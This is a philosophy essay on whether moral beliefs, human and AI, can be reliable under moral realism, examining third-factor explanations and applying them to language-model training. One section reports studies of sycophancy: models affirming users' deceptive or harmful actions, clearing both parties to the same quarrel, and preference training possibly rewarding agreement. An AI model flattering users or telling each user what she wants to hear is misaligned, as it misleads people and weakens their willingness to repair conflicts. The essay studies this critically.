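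Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case, in which someone accepts a mathematical claim because a website states it. He has no reason to think the website is a safe source or an unsafe one. His belief seems unjustified, which suggests that justification takes more than a lack of reasons for doubt. They reply that we are probably imagining a website widely known to be a sham, in which case he does have a reason for doubt. This reply is less convincing for the digital mind, since the user may know of nothing wrong with the models and still wonder why she should believe them. Modal security doesn't help here, because it is a principle about how people lose justification rather than gain it.

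Developers can also produce stability on purpose. One company could fine-tune its models on thousands of examples that condemn deleting the digital mind, while a rival used thousands that permit it. Each company's models might then repeat the verdict they were trained on in 100 runs out of 100. If the question has a single, necessary answer, one company's models would be right in every run and the other's would always be wrong. A user who knew only that both verdicts were stable could not tell which to believe.

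## Third-factor explanations of human moral reliability

A realist who wants more than stable belief can look for something that links moral beliefs to moral facts even though neither causes the other. Ip (2020), in *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, gives an example from outside ethics. Swallowing a witch's pill makes a person believe that an earthquake has just struck a certain city, and also causes an earthquake there. Neither the belief nor the earthquake causes the other, but the person isn't right by accident, because the pill causes both.

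In ethics, philosophers call whatever plays the part of the pill a third factor. If *F* is a natural fact and *p* is a moral claim, the explanation has this form:

1. *F* causes people to believe that *p*.
2. Given some moral principle, *F* makes *p* true.
3. So where *F* holds, people believe that *p*, and they are right.

*F* causes the belief in the ordinary way, through brains and upbringing, but it explains the moral fact constitutively rather than causally. In Schechter's terms, this means that the fact holds in virtue of *F*. When Tom kicks his dog, the dog's pain upsets the neighbour and leads her to judge that he acted wrongly. If it is wrong to cause needless pain, the same pain also makes his act wrong. The moral principle replaces the witch's magic, and most of the dispute is about whether a realist may rely on that principle.

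### From natural selection to true judgments

David Enoch's third-factor explanation relies on the principle that "survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good" (quoted in Klenk 2017, *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*). The rest of his explanation comes from biology.

Babies die if nobody feeds them. Ancestors who felt strongly moved to feed their babies therefore left more descendants, and the tendency spread. People with this tendency felt that they had to feed their babies and found neglect shocking. Once they had language, they called looking after children good and abandoning them bad. We can explain these judgments without assuming that they were true. But if survival is at least somewhat good, then what promotes survival is usually somewhat good too, and feeding babies promotes it. The fact that food keeps babies alive then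 explains both why people came to approve of feeding them and why feeding them is good. Similar explanations cover avoiding injury, keeping the peace at home and sharing food with people who will return the favour.

Because Enoch calls survival "at least somewhat" good, he can say that other things are good too and that survival isn't worth every sacrifice. The qualification also helps him deal with adaptive behaviour that looks wicked. A man may have left more children by murdering a rival. On Enoch's principle, the murderer's survival had some value, but so did the victim's, so it doesn't follow that the murder was good. If selection also inclined people to think such killings were fine, that belief was false. Enoch can accept this because he claims only that selection gave us a fairly good starting point, which we could then improve by reasoning.

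Schechter points out that reflection has to begin from some beliefs, and if those are wildly unreliable, even careful reflection probably won't lead to the truth. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how reliable they need to be. Suppose a woman tests a proposed moral principle against her judgments about nine cases and accepts the principle if most of them support it. If each judgment has a 60% chance of correctly indicating whether the principle is true, independently of the others, the majority will be right 73% of the time. At 70%, it will be right 90% of the time. At 50%, it will do no better than chance, and at 40%, it will be right only 27% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judgment.

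By this measure, Enoch doesn't need much initial accuracy, but he needs the errors to be fairly independent. If selection biased people towards their own group, a woman's nine judgments about outsiders could all be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them with one another would only make her more confident. To correct the bias, she would need some accurate judgments that the bias had not affected.

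Reflection may also lead people from the same starting point to different conclusions. Two people could share the same roughly accurate beliefs about food, children and safety, remove every inconsistency from their views, and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters. Enoch's factor would explain why both of them started near the truth, but not why either should end up with the right answer about factory farming.

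### Pleasure, rights and social needs

Other philosophers have chosen different factors. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, notes that this is the main difference between their accounts.

Knut Skarsaune's principle is that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, with exceptions such as a torturer's enjoyment. Natural selection made sweet fruit, warmth and company pleasant, and people tend to think well of what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good, they are usually right. Unlike Enoch, Skarsaune doesn't have to assume that survival is good. He can also say that someone who enjoys a rich dessert is right to think the experience is good, even though it doesn't help her survive. However, his principle covers less of morality. Many people think they should keep a promise to a dead friend even if nobody will get any pleasure from it, and the principle doesn't explain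 how they could know this.

Erik Wielenberg assumes that creatures like us have rights. A person can't believe that she has rights unless she has fairly sophisticated mental capacities, and Wielenberg holds that these same capacities give her rights. Evolution explains why people have the capacities. It follows that anybody who believes she has rights is correct, much as anybody who thinks "I am thinking" is correct. This connects belief and truth more tightly than Enoch's explanation does, but it doesn't tell us which rights people have. A slaveholder who believed he had a right to own other people also had these capacities, which may have given him some rights but didn't give him a right to own people.

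David Copp's third factor is a society's needs. As Ip explains, Copp thinks a moral code is justified for a society if its members could rationally choose it as the code that best serves their needs and values. Every society needs peace among its members, for instance. A society whose code discouraged violence would have kept the peace more easily than a similar society without such a code, and its members would have left more descendants. So people came to accept such codes and to believe what the codes required. Copp also thinks justified codes determine which moral claims are true, so the same needs explain both the beliefs and the truths.

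This account covers honesty, promises and property as well as pain and survival, but it relies on a more controversial principle. A hungry society might meet its needs better with a code that allowed raids on its neighbours than with one that forbade them, but few people would conclude that the raids were right. Copp is also a naturalist, so he can say that for an act to be right is for it to meet the standards of a justified code. A non-naturalist who borrows his explanation needs a separate moral principle to connect the code with what is right.

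### Whether the realist may assume the principle

Each of these explanations uses a moral belief to defend moral beliefs. Vavova compares this to a patient whose optometrist suspects she is colour-blind. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to her, so her colour vision must be fine. Her reasoning is useless because she relies on the ability the optometrist has questioned. Sharon Street similarly accuses third-factor explanations of begging the question.

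Being able to give a third-factor explanation is not evidence that one's moral beliefs are true, because creatures with false moral beliefs could give one too. Darwin's hive-bee people believe that sisters have a sacred duty to kill their brothers. One of their philosophers could argue that selection favoured this belief because the killings helped the hive survive, that survival is at least somewhat good, as Enoch holds, and that the belief is therefore roughly true. If the killings are terrible, nothing in the form of her explanation reveals it.

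A realist can reply that she never offered her third-factor explanation as evidence that her moral beliefs are reliable. Schechter argues that the reliability challenge is about a tension within her own views, since she believes that her moral beliefs strikingly match the moral truths but seems unable to explain why. To remove the tension, she needs to explain the match, and she may use anything she believes to do so. We already rely on our senses to explain why our senses are reliable. If we had to set aside everything we learned by perception, we would have good reason to distrust perception, because only a small proportion of possible perceptual systems would produce true beliefs. Vavova argues more generally that if we may keep only the beliefs we can vindicate without circularity, we will have to give up all our beliefs, not just the moral ones.

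Vavova also presents a dilemma for critics who claim that evolution has probably made our moral beliefs mistaken. If we may assume some moral claims, such as that pain is bad, then we can identify where selection led us towards the truth and use those cases to correct our beliefs elsewhere. If we may not assume any, then as far as we know morality could be about anything, including survival, so we have no reason to think that selection led us away from the truth.

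This is a good answer to a critic who claims to have evidence that our moral beliefs are false. But the critic who presses the reliability challenge claims only that our beliefs lose their support when we learn that nothing connects them to the facts. Vavova treats the demand to explain how we could know causally inert facts as a separate and older challenge. She allows that it may have some sceptical force and does not try to answer it.

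The comparison with perception shows that circularity alone isn't a fatal objection. We can use our eyes to discover that our eyes are unreliable. A straight stick looks bent in water, and a colour-blind man can find out from other people that he confuses two colours. Enoch's explanation can also fail by a person's own standards. Someone who thinks that only impartial happiness matters may decide that selection gave us a bad start by making us favour our relatives. The two cases still differ, because our explanation of vision describes how eyes respond to differences between red and blue surfaces, while Enoch's describes nothing that responds to whether survival is good.

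Selim Berker doubts that this difference helps perception. He imagines a book of unknown origin about a period for which we have no other records. Halfway through, we read that people carefully checked books of this kind and destroyed the inaccurate ones. Berker thinks this gives us no reason to trust the book, since the passage is only as reliable as the rest of the book. He seems to be right. But suppose we instead read that a monkey produced the book by jumping on a keyboard, and that every word happens to be true. We would trust this book less than Berker's, although neither passage has independent support. A critic can therefore accept that no source of belief can establish its own reliability and still object that the non-naturalist's account of moral belief is too much like the monkey's book.

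### Moon's pills

Andrew Moon has tried to show that a belief can sometimes protect the faculty that produced it without begging the question. In his main example, as Klenk describes it, a pill called XX destroys the reliability of the cognitive faculties of 95% of the people who take it. If you know only that you have taken it, you should think there is a 5% chance that your faculties are still reliable, and you can't reassure yourself by reasoning about it. But suppose that before you took it, a scientist you knew to be trustworthy told you that you were among the 5% who are immune. Moon thinks that as long as you keep this in mind, you never gain a reason to doubt your faculties. He calls this kind of belief a defeater-deflector because it stops the information about the pill from undermining your trust in them.

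In a contrasting case, a friend tells you that your dinner contained a pill that ruins most people's colour vision. You have already decided that the wall is red and the bowl is white, but these beliefs can't reassure you that your colour vision still works. The question for Enoch is whether "survival is at least somewhat good" is more like the scientist's report or more like "the wall is red", and Moon says he doesn't know.

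Klenk argues that a third-factor explanation is nothing like the scientist's report. He begins with a problem for the XX case. Anton is immune to the pill and Bert isn't, but both vividly remember a scientist saying that they were immune. Bert's memory is false. The two memories feel exactly the same, so Klenk thinks Anton can rely on his only if facts he can't check can affect what he is justified in believing. This is a reasonable worry about a pill that damages memory, but it matters less in ethics, because nobody claims that evolution has given moral philosophers false memories.

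Klenk's other objections apply to ethics more directly. The scientist had not taken the pill, but evolution has shaped everyone, so no unaffected expert can tell us that our moral judgment is sound. You also heard the scientist's report before you took the pill. A reader may have believed that survival is good before she read Street's argument, but natural selection had influenced her long before she had any moral beliefs.

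If the doubt concerns only one faculty, we can use others to answer it. Someone who has taken the colour pill can still rely on his memory that a friend told him he was immune to it. Similarly, a realist could rely on a non-moral source of information if it showed that her moral judgment was reliable. Klenk concludes that evolutionary biology couldn't be such a source, because looking after children would have helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not it was good.

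Klenk is probably right that Moon's example doesn't help Enoch. The scientist's report deflects the doubt because your good reason for believing it did not depend on the result of taking the pill. Our belief that survival is good relies on moral judgment, which is what the critic questions. But Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that the reliability challenge undercuts our moral beliefs unless something prevents it. A realist who agrees with Schechter that the challenge only asks for an explanation can reject this assumption. A poor explanation would count against her theory, but she could still use her moral beliefs to look for a better explanation.

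### A dart that settles two things

Rosie, the robot whose goal is written in a sealed envelope, would be in a good position if her story were slightly different. Suppose a witch throws a dart at the periodic table. She writes an instruction in the envelope to produce as much as possible of whichever element the dart hits, and makes Angela Merkel associate that element with apple pie. The dart hits helium. Eccentric Ed telephones Merkel as before and gives Rosie a desire for helium.

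If Rosie learns all this, she can trust her desire. The periodic table has 118 elements, and if the dart was equally likely to hit any of them, the probability that the envelope favours helium was originally 1 in 118. But Rosie was certain to want helium if the dart hit it and certain not to want it otherwise, so the probability rises to 1 once she considers her desire. The envelope has no effect on her, so this is a third-factor explanation that plainly works.

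It works because the dart determines the instruction in the envelope. If the dart had hit oxygen, the instruction and Rosie's desire would both have been different. Rosie can also find out about the dart without first knowing what is in the envelope, so she doesn't have to assume that helium is the right answer.

Enoch's factor resembles the dart when we consider particular acts. Suppose a berry nourishes children. This makes feeding it to them good and leads parents to approve of it. If the berry had been poisonous, feeding it to children would have been bad, and parents would have learned to disapprove. The berry's effect on children is a natural fact that determines both the moral truth and the parents' belief, at least if survival is good.

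But no natural fact determines whether survival is good. According to the non-naturalist, survival would have been good even if selection had favoured creatures who thought the opposite. Ip therefore says that Enoch's factor coheres with moral truth, whereas moral truth depends on Copp's and Wielenberg's factors. Schechter says that, on Enoch's account, facts about what promotes survival constitutively explain the moral facts. These descriptions are compatible if Schechter's applies to acts like feeding a child and Ip's applies to the principle that survival is good. A basic moral truth does not hold in virtue of any particular natural fact, so no natural fact can do for it what the dart does for the envelope. Copp and Wielenberg face the same problem with their basic principles. We also can't discover that survival is good without relying on moral judgment, whereas Rosie can learn about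 the dart from Ed.

Andreas Mogensen objects that Enoch has only replaced one coincidence with another. Enoch no longer has to posit an unexplained match between many moral beliefs and the moral facts, but he now has to posit one between what selection favours and what is good. Enoch admits that "a miracle remains" and that this makes his view less plausible, but he thinks the loss of plausibility is acceptable.

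One coincidence is normally much easier to accept than many. Enoch's explanation shows that our moral beliefs could all be right if natural selection happened to favour something good, which is an improvement on having to explain each belief separately. But selection influenced many of these beliefs together, so they were never like unrelated guesses that would each need their own luck. In the original story, moreover, Rosie also needs only one stroke of luck, which is for Merkel to associate apple pie with whatever the envelope favours.

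### Baras's shorter explanation

Baras thinks realists don't need Enoch's principle and that no miracle remains. He accepts that we usually can't explain a match by explaining each side separately. For example, Field imagines two supposedly unconnected people, John and Judy, who keep turning up in the same places. Even if we knew why each of them went to each café and cinema they visited, the match would still be extremely improbable.

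It is also not enough to explain why someone was bound to have a belief. Baras imagines believing, out of wishful thinking, that *The Philosopher's Annual* will choose his article as one of the ten best of the year. Suppose that he is so prone to wishful thinking that he could not easily have believed otherwise, and that the editors do choose it. His belief is stable and true, but the editors could easily have overlooked the article, so the belief's stability doesn't explain why he was right.

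Basic moral truths, however, could not have been different, so Baras thinks the realist only has to explain her moral beliefs, without separately explaining the moral facts and connecting the two explanations. Any evolutionary or cultural account can therefore replace Enoch's, provided the process it describes made those beliefs likely.

Several philosophers, including Enoch, told Baras that this leaves out an essential condition, that evolution aimed at something good. Baras replies that nature can have an aim only in the sense that it tends to bring something about. If evolution was likely to give us the moral beliefs we have, and those beliefs are true, then it aimed at giving us true moral beliefs, which is surely a good aim. So any process that made us likely to hold these beliefs will meet the extra condition.

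This reply makes the condition too easy to satisfy. The hive-bee philosopher could say the same about the process that led her to approve of killing her brothers, and Rosie could say it if the contents of the envelope were necessary and her desire for helium were inevitable. If the envelope did favour helium, on Baras's account she would have a complete explanation of why her desire matched it. But unlike the story about the dart, this explanation would not help her work out what is in the envelope, because she would have to be confident that it favoured helium before she could use the explanation.

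Baras has a related doubt about his own proposal, which implies that necessary facts never need the kind of explanation Field demands, because their probability is always 1. He worries that a necessary fact might still be a striking coincidence, although he hasn't found a convincing example.

The miracle that Enoch admits, the match between what natural selection favours and what is good, may have been inevitable or nearly so. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction almost by definition, and if it is a basic moral truth that survival is good, that could not have been false. On Baras's account, there is then nothing left to explain. Enoch and Mogensen both think the match would still need explaining. If they are right, a nearly inevitable match can still be a coincidence, and Baras's explanation of moral reliability is incomplete.

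## Whether a third factor could reach a model through its training data

A language model did not evolve by natural selection, so if a third factor explains why its moral verdicts are right, that factor must have reached the model through training. This could happen in three ways, and each needs a bridging principle, a moral claim that connects what causes the verdicts to their truth.

| Route | Factor | Causal path | Bridging principle |
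|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Whatever made human moral judgments roughly true, such as what helps people survive | The factor shapes people's judgments, people write them down, and the model copies them | The one that works for people, such as "survival is at least somewhat good" |
| Approval | What people approve of | Raters prefer some replies, and training makes similar replies more likely | "What people approve of is at least somewhat good" |
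| Coherence | Links between moral claims | People's writing reflects the links, and the model uses them to fill gaps and correct errors | "Moral truths fit together, so a claim that fits the rest is probably true" |

Coherence fits the third-factor pattern only loosely. A dog's pain can make it wrong to kick the dog, but coherence between two moral claims doesn't make either of them true. It could only help a model work out which claims are true.

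### Copying human judgments

With one extra step, Enoch's account of human moral belief also applies to a model. Natural selection led people to approve of feeding babies. Those people wrote that neglecting a baby is wrong, and a model that has learned to predict their writing gives the same verdict. If survival is at least somewhat good, the fact that food keeps babies alive explains why feeding them is good and, less directly, why the model judges that it is. This extension needs no new moral principle, but it still depends on selection having happened to favour something good, which Enoch admits is a weakness of his account.

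The extra step usually costs some accuracy. Let *p* be the proportion of moral questions that people answer correctly and *m* the proportion on which the model gives the same answer as people. If every question has two possible answers, the model is right when people are right and it matches them, and also when people are wrong and it doesn't. If its mismatches are independent of people's errors, then:

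model's accuracy = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

If people are right 80% of the time and the model matches them 90% of the time, the model is right 74% of the time (0.72 + 0.02). If people are right only 55% of the time, the model is right 54% of the time with the same match rate (0.495 + 0.045). A benchmark that compared the model's verdicts with people's would score it at 90% in both cases.

Independence means that the model is equally likely to depart from human opinion whether people are right or wrong. The model with the better teachers would be right 90% of the time if every departure corrected a human mistake, and 70% of the time if every departure introduced one. A realist who wants a model to be more reliable than the people it learned from therefore needs something that makes it disagree with them mainly when they are wrong, and predicting text accurately doesn't do this.

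### Learning morality from testimony

People also learn much of their morality from what others tell them. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that all justified moral belief ultimately rests on testimony. On this view, a girl whose mother tells her that kicking dogs for fun is wrong has some justification for believing it just because her mother said so. Jones doesn't claim to have shown that the view is true.

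Part of the case for the view about testimony comes from moral education. Mathematics has had prodigies such as Srinivasa Ramanujan and Terence Tao, but no child has written a great work of moral philosophy, and we don't ask children for moral advice. If people discovered moral truths by intuition, as some philosophers think they discover mathematical ones, we might expect a few moral prodigies. Jones thinks the view about testimony predicts their absence, while rival views need a further explanation for it. But a child who has never had a job or raised a family also lacks much of the non-moral knowledge that good advice requires. That would explain the lack of prodigies even if she could see for herself that suffering is bad.

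If moral justification does come only from testimony, a model that learns from text has the same basic source of moral evidence as people. Toddlers are told that they mustn't hurt the cat, and the training text contains many sentences like that. But a toddler usually believes what her mother tells her, whereas pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting the mother's words and a villain's reply. Post-training has to determine which of the two the model will sound like.

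The obvious objection is that the first person to make a moral claim can't have learned it from testimony. Jones imagines a cave dweller, Ugg, who tells his friend Grugg that it is wrong to harm other cave dwellers. If testimony is the only source of moral knowledge, Ugg doesn't know this, so it seems that Grugg can't learn it from him. Jones replies with an example from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teacher gives her class an accurate account of evolution without believing it. Her pupils can come to know that the theory is true, although she doesn't know it herself. If this is right, a speaker has to be reliable but needn't know or believe what she says. A model could then pass on moral knowledge even if it has no beliefs.

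Lackey's teacher is reliable because she presents evidence that biologists collected. Ugg had no such evidence, and Jones suggests explaining his reliability with Enoch's third-factor account or another of the usual replies. As Jones accepts, explaining what justifies moral beliefs is different from explaining why they are reliable. Testimony can pass reliability from Ugg to Grugg and eventually to a model, but Ugg must already have been reliable for some other reason.

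Moral opinions may also become less reliable as they are passed down. Suppose that Ugg's generation was right about 80% of moral questions, and that each later generation matched the one before on 90% of them, with no other influence on its opinions. By the formula for copying, accuracy would fall to 74%, then 69%, then 65%, and after ten generations to about 53%, which is hardly better than guessing.

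Human moral opinion need not have decayed like this, because a third factor such as pain affects every generation directly. Every child finds out for herself that being hit hurts. Models trained on the output of other models would have no such correction. Jones discusses a problem called justification laundering, in which someone says something without justification, hears it back from somebody else, and apparently becomes justified in believing it. Something similar could happen if a user posts a model's verdict online and a developer includes the post in the next training set. The verdict would then look like one more person's opinion.

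### Combining many voices

A model learns from millions of writers, and a large group's majority view can be much more reliable than its members' individual views. If 1,001 writers each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. A model that matched the majority on 90% of such questions would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 54% if it matched a single writer equally often.

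Whether a model gives the majority's verdict depends partly on how its software chooses words. Drawing the next word at random from the model's probabilities is like asking one randomly chosen writer, while always taking the most probable word is like taking a majority vote among all the writers.

The vote helps much less if the writers make the same mistakes. Suppose a bias towards one's own group affects 30% of moral questions. Each writer is right 20% of the time on those questions and 70% on the others, so she is still right 55% of the time overall. The majority of a very large group of writers will be right about nearly all the other questions and wrong about nearly all those affected by the bias. The majority will therefore be right 70% of the time, and a model that matches it on 90% of questions will be right 66% of the time.

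Voting can even make a model less accurate than copying a single writer would. If a milder bias affects 60% of questions, each writer might be right 40% of the time on those and 77.5% of the time on the rest, which again averages 55%. With very many writers, the majority would be wrong on almost all of the affected questions and right on almost all of the rest, so it would be right only about 40% of the time overall.

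Shared biases are quite likely in ethics because natural selection influenced everyone, and writers read the same books and live under similar laws. Dale and Saad point out that a system may also inherit errors about values from the people who set its goals. For their parliament of AIs, they consider requiring the members to reason and vote separately to reduce the risk of groupthink. This could keep the members from picking up one another's mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a bias they had all learned from the same text.

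### Approval as the factor

If what people approve of is at least somewhat good, post-training favours something good, just as natural selection does on Enoch's account. Approval would then explain both why a model recommends something and why that thing is good.

People usually approve of kindness and honesty, and some philosophers think it is good in itself for people to get what they want. But the premise that what people approve of is "at least somewhat good" is too weak to support most moral verdicts. Crowds once approved of public executions. Even if their approval gave the executions some value, it wouldn't follow that the executions were right. A model trained on the crowd's ratings would probably still classify them as right. Dale and Saad note that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. They think our moral record suggests that giving AIs human preferences could cause a catastrophe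 as easily as prevent one.

Raters also judge replies rather than the acts the replies describe. A woman who asks about a quarrel with her sister may prefer the reply that takes her side, whoever was in the wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or other harms. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

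*ELEPHANT* (2025) tested models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, models cleared the writer 42% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. These rates measure disagreement with the forum, which could have been mistaken.

A stronger test, which doesn't depend on who is right, uses the benchmark's 1,591 pairs of posts. In each pair, the second post retells the first writer's quarrel from the other party's point of view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model must make inconsistent moral judgments to favour both users. If clearing one of them means blaming the other, at least one verdict is false. Each user may still be pleased with the reply she gets, so her approval can't be what makes it true.

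Other measures of sycophancy are harder to interpret. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the benchmark's scores for single replies count warmth as sycophancy. A reply can acknowledge that the woman's sister hurt her feelings without blaming the sister.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. If raters tend to prefer replies that accept the user's assumptions, the reward model may learn to reward agreement, and further training then exaggerates the tendency. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was there before preference training began. After training on example answers alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in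 only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

One of the three benchmarks in that study uses the scores that *FIGS* criticises, so it may partly have measured warmth, but the other two showed a similar pattern. If Yang and colleagues are right, the developers' choice of text and example answers matters more than the raters' preferences. A realist could treat that choice as another form of approval, though only by a few people at one company.

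The result also depends on whose approval developers collect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examines three sets of human ratings. It calculates the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, so raters' overall preference for agreement was modest. When a user made an invalid moral claim, the difference was 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 for Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study people's different values. An automated judge decided which moral claims were invalid, so these figures compare raters' approval with another opinion about morality.

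Information about an individual user can have a similar effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

A realist could use a more demanding principle, that something is good if people would approve of it after careful thought and with full information. Dale and Saad mention such idealised preferences as one possible target for alignment. This principle is more plausible, but it weakens the causal side of the explanation, because the raters' actual approval changed the weights, and they gave it quickly and with only the knowledge they had. To restore the connection, the realist would have to show that the raters' actual approval usually matches what they would think under better conditions, which is another claim about human moral reliability.

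### Filling gaps from the links between truths

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and mistakes in their training text because true things are connected in a "relatively simple web". Queloz (2025) examines this idea in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* He calls a set of truths systematic if they are consistent and support one another, so that some can be inferred from others.

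His example, taken from Nicholas Rescher, is a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross in it. Suppose a description of the grid rules out the top row, the bottom row and the right-hand square of the middle row. We can work out that the cross isn't in the right-hand column, even if the description omits this. A model could fill gaps in its training text in the same way.

Systematic truths also help to expose mistakes. Queloz compares a model to a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story may be consistent, but it will probably conflict with something the detective firmly establishes, and she can then reconsider everything the witnesses told her. If two accounts are equally coherent, a developer can give extra weight to sources known to be reliable. The inheritance route lacked this way of finding mistakes, which would make a model disagree with people mainly when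 they are wrong.

Training encourages consistency only indirectly. Queloz explains that predicting the next word doesn't require a model to be consistent, although consistency may help it predict. He also says that raters tend to mark down replies that contradict themselves, but that a model can give a consistent reply without having used the connections between truths to find it. He wrote this in early 2025, and better training may reduce the problem, but his main objection would apply even to a perfectly consistent model.

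Moral truths may not form a system. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are many basic values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale or general rule settles the conflicts. Suppose a dying man asks his daughter whether his late brother ever forgave him, and the brother never did. Honesty requires her to tell him, but kindness requires her not to. Pluralists say both demands may be real, and she hasn't necessarily made a mistake if she can't reconcile them. If two beliefs about where a town is conflict, at least one is false. If pluralists are right, this may not hold for beliefs about what the daughter ought to do, so a model can't rely on conflicts between its moral beliefs to find its errors.

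Making a model's moral judgments consistent could even introduce errors. The model might end up with a rule that honesty always comes first, or that only happiness matters, because either rule would remove the conflict. The psychologist Joshua Greene favours utilitarianism for AI partly because it offers one system for weighing all values. That would be an advantage if morality is systematic, but otherwise the most systematic theory may be false.

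Queloz notes that pluralism is compatible with realism, so a non-naturalist can't dismiss his argument as a disguised form of scepticism. She could instead say that he exaggerates the disorder. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against it" can both belong to a consistent set of moral truths. Even if the daughter has no way of knowing how to weigh them, she can still infer that honesty would count in favour of telling a dying aunt too. On this view, moral truths have enough structure for us to infer which considerations matter in a new case, but often not enough for us to infer which should outweigh the others.

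Coherence also doesn't protect against a bad starting point. Someone who believes that all people are equal and that slavery is acceptable can remove the conflict by rejecting slavery, or by denying that slaves are fully human, as many slaveholders did. Jones makes a related point about theories that base justification on coherence, noting that a person could make her beliefs coherent by dropping one at random. The detective avoids this problem because she can establish some facts without relying on the witnesses. A developer who wants to give extra weight to reliable moral sources has to make a moral judgment about whether to trust the abolitionist or the slaveholder.

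### Training on the opposite values

Suppose Darwin's hive-bee people train a language model on their own books. They could give all three explanations of why its verdicts are reliable. Their philosophers already have a third-factor explanation of their belief that sisters should kill their brothers, and the model has inherited that belief. Their raters approve of its replies, and what people approve of is at least somewhat good. Their books also fit together well, and the model can infer from them that a sister should kill a brother who has returned from another hive.

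They can reassure themselves with the same arithmetic. Suppose they disagree with us on every question in a list of two-answer moral questions. If we are right about 80% of the questions, they are right about 20%, and a model that matches them 90% of the time is right 26% of the time. But if they assume that they are right about 80%, they will calculate that their model is right 74% of the time, as we do for ours.

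A constructivist may not see this as a problem. Dale and Saad compare morality, as constructivists see it, to etiquette, where different attitudes would have led to different rules. On that view, each community's model could be right about its own morality, whereas a non-naturalist has to say that at least one of the models is badly wrong.

She can reply that the hive-bee people's explanation fails because killing one's brothers is terrible, and that she may rely on her own moral beliefs to say so, as she does when she explains human reliability. She can add that a community with false beliefs about the planets could train a model on them and explain the model's supposed reliability in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of her right to keep trusting a model she already had moral reasons to trust. But astronomers can settle the disagreement about the planets with a telescope, and she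 has no similar way to settle hers with the hive-bee people. Her explanation wouldn't help someone choose between the two models unless they already knew which community was right.

Defenders of the inheritance route can also reply that if natural selection made some beliefs about survival nearly inevitable, no developer could easily have had a training set with the opposite beliefs. This reply doesn't help with beliefs about slavery, because whole societies defended slavery in writing for centuries. It helps even less with approval, since a developer can change whose approval counts just by choosing different raters, as the difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment shows.

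### Questions people have not settled

When people disagree about a moral question, inheriting their views does little to make a model reliable. The model can copy the majority or survey the arguments, but even copying reliably can't make a divided source more reliable, unless the writers' errors are independent enough for a vote to help. Training on approval is no more helpful, because different raters will reward different answers and the model may tell each user what she wants to hear.

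Only coherence could take a model much further, and it works best when the new part of the question is non-moral. Suppose biologists discover that an animal thought incapable of pain feels it much as dogs do. A model that has inherited the belief that hurting dogs for fun is wrong, because they feel pain, can infer that hurting this animal for fun is wrong too, even if nobody has written about it. If the inherited belief is true and pain is what matters, the new verdict is also true. Pluralists can accept this inference, since amusement is a poor justification for hurting either animal.

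The digital mind that asks for the deletion of its only copy is a harder case. Respect for its wishes favours deleting it, but the value of its continued existence may count against doing so. A model can learn from human writing that both considerations matter, but people disagree about how to weigh them even when a human patient asks to die. If moral truths are as unsystematic as Queloz suspects, the model could get every connection between them right and still have no way to work out which consideration matters more in this case. The same may be true of factory farming if people agree about how much the hens suffer but still disagree about how much that suffering matters.

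## Replies that link moral belief to moral fact through concepts, insight or human nature

Third-factor explanations don't show how our beliefs about basic moral truths could be reliable, so some philosophers look for a more direct link between those truths and our beliefs about them. They have proposed that the link lies in moral concepts, rational insight, human nature, or a tendency of the universe to favour what is good.

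### Truths that come with the concept of wrongness

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argue that properly understanding the concept of wrongness is enough to let someone know some moral truths. Their examples include that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and wrong to break a promise just for convenience when someone is relying on it. They call these truths moral fixed points because they set the boundaries of morality. On their view, a code that left out most of them would not be a moral code.

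Each fixed point about wrongness is only a claim that an act is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a reason against it that other considerations might outweigh. The fixed points also apply only in worlds like ours and to "beings like us", who are mortal, have bodies, and can feel pain and make friends. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that if people came back to life shortly after being killed, killing might not even be pro tanto wrong.

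For Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about things that many people can share. On their view, each concept has an essence that determines what it applies to, and the essence of the concept of wrongness makes it apply to slaughtering people for fun. Conceptual truths of this kind needn't be obvious. For example, they think it is a conceptual truth that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, though this was far from obvious before 1963.

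Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use this to answer the reliability challenge. We understand the concepts of actuality and possibility, so we know that whatever is actual is possible, even though this fact has no effect on anyone. They say that we know the fixed points in the same way. They also reject Street's assumption that our concepts place no limits on what the moral truth could have been. If every possible morality for creatures like us contains the fixed points, it is no coincidence that evolution led us to a morality that contains them.

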